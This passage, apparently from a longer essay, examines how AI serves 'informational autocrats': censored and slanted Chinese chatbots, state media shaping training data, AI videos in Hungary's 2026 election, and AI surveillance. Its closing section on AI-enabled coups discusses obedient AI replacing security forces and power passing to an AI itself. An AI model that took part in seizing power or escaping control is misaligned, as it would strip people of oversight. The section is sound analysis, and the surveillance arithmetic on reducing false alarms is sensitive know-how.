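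Some answers were false or misleading, which is worse than a refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Two of the Chinese models also fell within that lower range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another answer described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space", without mentioning the Great Firewall.

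Weaker engineering seems unlikely to explain the differences, because Pan and Xu found much smaller gaps on 30 less sensitive questions, where a generally poor model should also have struggled. Refusals also varied less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the developers' choices matter more than the language of the training data. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, dates from before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also has academic origins, so its low refusal rate isn't clean evidence that the rules caused the other models' refusals.

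Newer evidence suggests that slanted answers may now be more common than refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers 21,708 trials with models that handle both images and text. The models followed the Chinese state's framing in 10.9% of trials and explicitly refused to answer in 4.1%. The framing appeared in about 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones, and every model tested used it more often in Chinese.

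### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence chatbots they have no legal power over. Developers train language models on huge numbers of web pages, and state media are free to read and widely copied, while many independent publishers now restrict access to their work. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence from the Chinese press to American chatbots.

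The researchers began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched. That is 1.64% of the Chinese portion, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded official sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

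Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave the models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases from memory, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues next tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its original training data, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes,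 while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The same slant appears in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt and which from an English one. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) finds that all 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based.

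Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's media, the more models' answers in its language favoured the regime compared with their answers in English. Good Authority reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These findings are correlations, and people in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. The Llama experiment makes the training-data explanation much more plausible, but nobody outside the companies can test it by retraining a commercial model without state media.

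Informational autocrats should benefit most where one government dominates most of what is written in a language, as with Hungarian and Turkish. A Venezuelan ruler would benefit less, because many other Spanish-speaking countries have media the regime doesn't control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so state media can influence their answers through search results too. The paper finds that drawing on state media aimed at foreign audiences makes answers diverge more between languages.

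Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been mostly unintentional. They worry that governments will now have a reason to publish with chatbots in mind.

### Why a slanted answer is hard to notice

When a government blocks a web page, the reader gets an error message, knows that something is missing and can look for a way round the block. A chatbot that leaves out the same facts still replies fluently. The reader has no original to compare the reply with and usually can't tell where its wording came from. Pan and Xu point out that even a refusal may come with an apology or a plausible excuse, and that people who know little about a subject are the least likely to spot a false answer. An informational autocrat also most needs to keep these people uninformed. Members of the informed elite who ask a chatbot about a banned subject may only be testing it.

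An informational autocrat has to hide censorship, so slanted answers are more useful than refusals. At BaiChuan's refusal rate of 60%, anyone who asked a few political questions would notice that something was wrong. Pan and Xu tested models rather than users, so it is still unknown how often people notice slanted answers.

The ruler also needs people to use the slanted chatbot. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but an informational autocrat who blocked popular foreign services would be censoring openly. Where foreign chatbots remain available, the ruler depends on their developers' choices and on whatever state media text is in their training data. Users can also check these chatbots' answers by asking again in English.

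### The Hungarian election of April 2026

Hungary's 2026 election was a real-world test of AI propaganda. Guriev names Viktor Orbán, who governed from 2010 to 2026, as a leader who turned an imperfect democracy into a spin dictatorship. The Budapest research institute Political Capital calls the system an informational autocracy. Orbán's party, Fidesz, set its messages centrally, and government-friendly media, proxy organisations and influencers repeated them. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Google and Meta, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. After Orbán had won four two-thirds majorities in a row, even many dissatisfied voters thought another victory was inevitable.

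Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the European Union in the autumn of 2025, before new EU rules took effect. Fidesz and its allies turned to other methods, including large numbers of AI-generated videos. The platforms' filters often failed to recognise these videos as political, so pages could still pay to promote them. When the platforms removed an ad, advertisers relaunched it almost at once.

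Most of the videos promoted the message that a victory for the opposition party TISZA would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The most notorious showed a young girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, and then his capture and execution. Copies on two Fidesz pages had 714,000 and 842,000 views. Krekó, Demény and colleagues describe others in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that showed TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Zelensky and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" that promised a tax on pets, and a tabloid with its promises went to every household despite a court ruling against them.

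Political Capital surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026. Krekó and colleagues report that 73% of respondents had come across AI-generated political content on social media, while Political Capital's later study gives 73% as the share of social media users. Among those who had seen AI-generated political videos, 37% said they had at some point believed a fake was real and 52% had been unsure. The survey also found that 90% considered the use of AI-generated or manipulated content in politics entirely unacceptable.

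These answers don't measure how the videos affected votes, because a voter can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. People who never realised a video was fake can't report having been fooled, so 37% is probably too low. Reported exposure was higher than average among TISZA supporters, at 88%, perhaps because they saw more of the videos or were quicker to recognise them as manipulation.

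Opinion on the war is a better guide to the videos' effect. In surveys by Policy Solutions, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Political Capital found that 78% of government supporters believed that Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider population rejected the claim. Fear might have fallen further without the videos, but they clearly didn't spread the message much beyond people who already supported Fidesz.

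Fidesz also published two to three times as much as TISZA on some platforms but got less response. Between 13 January and 13 March, Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions and Orbán's drew 2.8 million. In the final week, Magyar posted 61 times and Orbán 81 times, but Magyar received about 50% more interactions. Interactions measure enthusiasm, and sometimes anger, better than they measure persuasion, but they show that posting more was not enough to win more attention.

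On 12 April TISZA won 55.8% of the party-list vote cast in Hungary and 141 of the 199 seats, well above the 133 needed to change the constitution. Fidesz and its ally won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk won 5.9% and six seats.

### Why Fidesz lost

TISZA campaigned on falling living standards and poor public services, which in Guriev and Treisman's theory the general public can see for itself. Fidesz at first advertised its achievements and handed out money before the election, but gave these themes less prominence when they failed to change people's minds. An informational autocrat who can no longer claim to govern well has lost his main argument, and Fidesz substituted fear of war. Still, hardship alone doesn't explain the timing. As Political Capital points out, Orbán's government had for years blamed domestic failures on Brussels, migrants or George Soros, and its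 promise to keep Hungary out of the war had helped it win in 2022.

Corruption gave voters another reason to abandon Fidesz, and in 2026 the party's promise of peace also became a liability. Investigative journalists published leaked conversations between Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, and Russia's, Sergey Lavrov, and reported that Szijjártó regularly briefed Lavrov on sensitive EU discussions. The government denied wrongdoing and called the leak a wiretapping scandal. TISZA used the reports to argue that Fidesz, which presented itself as the defender of national sovereignty, had become dependent on Moscow.

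Magyar's arrival probably best explains why discontent turned into defeat. He was a former Fidesz insider, in the theory's terms a member of the informed elite who had stopped keeping quiet. TISZA won 30% in the 2024 European elections, three months after its formation. In a Medián poll from June 2025, 53% of respondents thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, against 44% for Orbán, and more people expected TISZA to win than Fidesz. The poll came before the advertising ban and the most notorious AI videos, so neither can have created the lead.

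Political Capital also considers advance warnings important. Magyar used leaks from inside the Fidesz communications operation to predict smears before they appeared, and journalists exposed Russian influence operations in advance. Psychological research on such warnings makes it plausible that they had an effect, but no one has measured how many Hungarian votes they changed. Political Capital also helped expose the Russian operations, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much the exposure mattered.

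Voters' disbelief in the propaganda is harder to treat as a separate cause. People who had already chosen Magyar had good reason to reject claims that he would start a war. Disbelief probably grew out of discontent and the new alternative, and then made both harder for Fidesz to contain. The propaganda also seems to have misled Fidesz. Pro-government pollsters kept reporting a Fidesz lead, and much of the party believed them. "We deceived ourselves", one Fidesz politician said after the election. This problem is close to the one in Gehlbach and colleagues' model of censorship.

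The result shows that heavy use of AI propaganda, even when backed by a dominant media network, can fail to keep an informational autocrat in power. It is much weaker evidence of how persuasive the videos were. Fidesz finished 19.5 points behind TISZA, so about one voter in ten would have had to switch from TISZA to Fidesz to close the gap. The videos could have gained or lost Fidesz two or three voters in a hundred without much changing the outcome. An effect of that size could decide a close election.

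The AI-generated content that defined the campaign was also mostly video, which Lin's team found much less persuasive than conversation. The regime left its strongest opponent free to campaign, and independent online media still reached a large audience. In Turkey, after İmamoğlu's arrest, voters may hear propaganda without a comparable candidate to answer it.

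## AI surveillance and whether it makes autocracies last longer

A ruler who cannot persuade voters to reject a rival may use surveillance to stop the rival earlier. Facial recognition, phone records and software that scans messages can show which officials are talking to journalists and who is organising a protest. An informational autocrat can then act against members of the informed elite one at a time, by ordering a tax inspection or having someone fired, before the general public hears from them. This reduces the need for mass arrests, which would damage the ruler's reputation.

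An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) says autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can discourage unrest before it starts. Bencherif gives an example in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. If the police identify the organisers of a Sunday protest on Saturday, they rarely have to break it up, because the organisers know that the police have seen them and that they could face charges or a ban from government jobs.

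Those organisers stay at home out of fear, whatever they think of the ruler's competence. Other citizens may notice only that the cameras help fight crime. The political scientist Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, says in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026) that facial recognition has a lot of support in China for that reason. The cameras can therefore frighten a few people and improve the ruler's reputation with the rest.

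AI surveillance makes informational autocracy harder to tell apart from rule by fear, because political killings could keep declining in a country where surveillance keeps people frightened. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) describe rule through surveillance as a third stage of autocracy. In the first, the state threatens brute force. In the second, for which they cite Guriev and Treisman, it uses propaganda and censorship. In the third, it monitors and predicts behaviour, and rewards or punishes individuals accordingly.

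Overt dictatorships use the same tools alongside open force. According to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population in Xinjiang. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the head of Russia's Investigative Committee said in July 2026 that AI video analysis had helped identify hundreds of suspects. The committee also uses AI to look for people it suspects of "extremist" activity.

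### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China in the 2010s. Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and police or other security agencies. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

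Chinese prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But local economic change could cause both protests and purchases, so the researchers used weather as a source of unrest unrelated to local budgets and politics. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether anyone protested locally. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Purchases also rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after the unrest that these conditions predicted.

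Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

Finding out whether the technology works is harder, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each prefecture reacted to weather that usually encourages unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had more of both AI and cameras, the effect was at least halved. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by civilian bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better-run local governments.

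In two of the four versions of the main test, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10% level, short of the usual 5% standard. AI purchases were not random, even though the weather was, so police who bought AI may have improved in other ways at the same time. In the paper's checks, neither police hiring nor local politicians' career incentives explained the result. The finding also mainly concerns surges in unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI goes with a fall in unrest of less than 0.01 standard deviations.

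The rest of the study is about innovation. Companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts bring in money and can give a company access to government data, which it can use to develop other products.

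This completes a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases lead to new technology, and the technology helps the regime control unrest. Beraja and colleagues call the possible outcome an "AI-tocracy", in which the regime and its AI industry sustain each other. They accept that most of the new products were minor inventions, and they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They also didn't directly measure whether the regime became more entrenched. Fewer protests in a rainy quarter may help a regime last, but the Chinese government was not close to falling in those years.

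The data also end before the nationwide protests of 2022 and before the spread of large language models. Later evidence is thin and less favourable to the theory. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as surveillance has expanded. They accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Many of the protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, which give people a reason to act even when the state watches them closely.

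### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that prediction has a limit that no technology can remove. A system that scores people for risk has to flag those who score above some threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is worse when real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If that accuracy rate holds for both opponents and everyone else, the system flags about ten opponents and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. In a country of 80 million, it would wrongly flag about 800,000 people. The police can ignore the flags, which makes the system useless, or follow them all up, which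 wastes resources and angers the public. If human analysts check the flags first, the work piles up and the regime loses the speed it wanted from AI.

The 10,000 false alarms depend on the 1% error rate as well as on the rarity of opponents, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. AI agents could lower the error rate by checking each flagged person's messages, travel records and contacts much as an analyst would, and thousands of agents could work at once. The table shows what happens if each check is also 99% accurate. The last column assumes that one in ten of the wrongly flagged people looks like an opponent in every record, so no agent clears them. The figures are invented to show the logic.

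| Stage | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged, if the checks make unrelated mistakes | Innocent people flagged, if a tenth always look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one check | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| After two checks | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

The last column is more realistic. A researcher who interviews dissidents, or a cousin who phones one every week, will look suspicious in any system that uses the same records, and more checks won't clear these people without new information. Still, the checks cut false alarms by nine-tenths and miss very few opponents. AI agents would not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed opponents, but they could make it much less severe for the regime.

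How much false positives hurt the regime also depends on what it does to the people it flags. It would struggle to hide the arrest of 10,000 people in a city of a million, but if it only monitored their messages more closely, they might never find out. In the interview with Truex, Roberts says that more accurate surveillance may cause less backlash and so become stronger. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the study of Chinese chatbots with Xu, adds that Chinese officials already tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone.

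Improvements in AI do less to weaken two other arguments by Anastasopoulos and Lian. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what a system is designed to detect, and an AI agent can't find evidence in messages they no longer send. The second is that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Roberts describes a related problem identified by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Censorship and self-censorship leave models with few examples of dissent to learn from, so the models may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly say what they had kept to themselves.

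There may also be no correct answer for an agent to find, because someone who will join a protest next year may not know it yet. If the police stop that person in advance, they never learn whether the prediction was right. Bencherif warns that authorities can treat the flag as proof.

An informational autocrat, however, mostly needs to watch people whose names the state already knows. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. Suppose a ruler monitors 5,000 journalists, officials and activists, and 500 of them are planning something the ruler wants to stop. A system with the same 99% accuracy would flag 495 of the 500 and only 45 of the other 4,500. The dilemma is much more serious for a regime that wants to search its whole population.

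### China's health codes and Iran's cameras

During the pandemic, China's Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had to quarantine, with no workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. That November, anger at the lockdowns led to protests in many cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

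The protests show that extensive surveillance can fail to contain widespread anger, but they are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The officials in Henan misused the codes on purpose, so a more accurate system would not have helped the depositors. Pan attributes the protests to lockdowns that had damaged daily life for a large share of the population, whether or not an algorithm had misjudged the people affected. She doubts that surveillance would cause a similar backlash if its mistakes affected only a few people.

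After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

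The dilemma doesn't explain this failure either, because it concerns finding rare opponents. Iran had more opponents than it could punish one by one, and more accurate cameras would not have changed that. Surveillance deters people only while they expect to be punished, and once millions were on the streets, the regime needed people willing to shoot protesters.

### Exports to governments that are becoming autocratic

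Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, think AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. China added digital tools to a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations it had built over decades. A government without such a network can now buy facial recognition and other parts of the system as a package.

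A March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African countries had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance equipment, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The real total is higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the others. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to the South China Morning Post.

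Governments justify the systems as protection against crime and terrorism, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce either. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* says the report found clearer evidence that surveillance equipment appears around opposition activity and protest routes. This suggests a political purpose, although cameras and protests are both common in city centres for other reasons.

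Spending on AI surveillance doesn't show that it keeps governments in power. Kenya, one of the largest buyers, still had big youth-led protests in 2024 and 2025. Governments can also struggle to use the equipment well. The Insider reports that only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. Russia's security service, the FSB, also commissioned a system to identify opposition figures and forecast protests from news reports, but the contractor failed to complete it.

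Trade data offer some support for Carrozza and colleagues' view. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by Chinese exporters and 215 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions but may not have caused it, because a government already weakening the courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort. The study also groups autocracies and weak democracies together, so it can't show which gains more.

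Buyers also come to depend on their suppliers. Pan points out that China, or an American AI company, could cut off a foreign government's access to its models. The risk is smaller with open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Chinese companies have released many of these.

### Could AI replace the people who refuse orders?

The strongest argument that AI could entrench autocracies is that machines could replace the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders. Some regimes have fallen because these people refused to obey. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in an essay quoted by Truex, writing that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that AI-enabled autocracies would not. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power, arguing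 that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them.

Replacing security forces with obedient machines would matter more than better surveillance. Mass protest is dangerous to a regime partly because the security forces may change sides. Iran may have used foreign militias partly to reduce this risk, since foreigners have fewer ties to the crowd. Obedient machines would reduce the risk much further than foreign militias do.

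The argument that AI surveillance makes autocracies last longer is more about coercion than spin. Guriev and Treisman assume in their model that force is expensive. If AI made force cheap and reliable, a ruler would no longer need to be popular, which would remove the main reason to be an informational autocrat.

The fall in Chinese police hiring suggests that AI has so far replaced some of the people who carry out surveillance. Replacing the people who make arrests or fire on crowds would require capable robots or armed drones as well as software, and no regime is known to have done this on a large scale.

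Roberts and Pan doubt that AI favours rulers in general. Roberts describes surveillance as a cat-and-mouse game in which people learn to evade each new method. She also thinks AI could do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching official documents for evidence of corruption. Pan notes that China had pervasive cameras and preventive repression before generative AI, so the new models may change less than people expect. These are good replies to claims about surveillance, but they don't answer the argument about obedience, because evidence of corruption is of little use to citizens if the ruler has no reason to fear the courts, the army or protesters.

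A better reply is that the ruler would depend on AI. A comment under the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it. A dictator who had replaced his army with AI would be in the same position. He would rely on engineers who could alter the system and on safety tests that he probably couldn't judge. Copies of one model might also all fail together, or all start obeying someone else, whereas soldiers can disagree about an order.

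An autocrat who relies on AI instead of human forces could lose power to whoever controls the AI, or to the AI itself. That risk makes one person less likely to rule securely for decades, but it doesn't make a return to democracy more likely. But a ruler who understood the danger might keep human forces as a counterweight, and those forces could still refuse an order.
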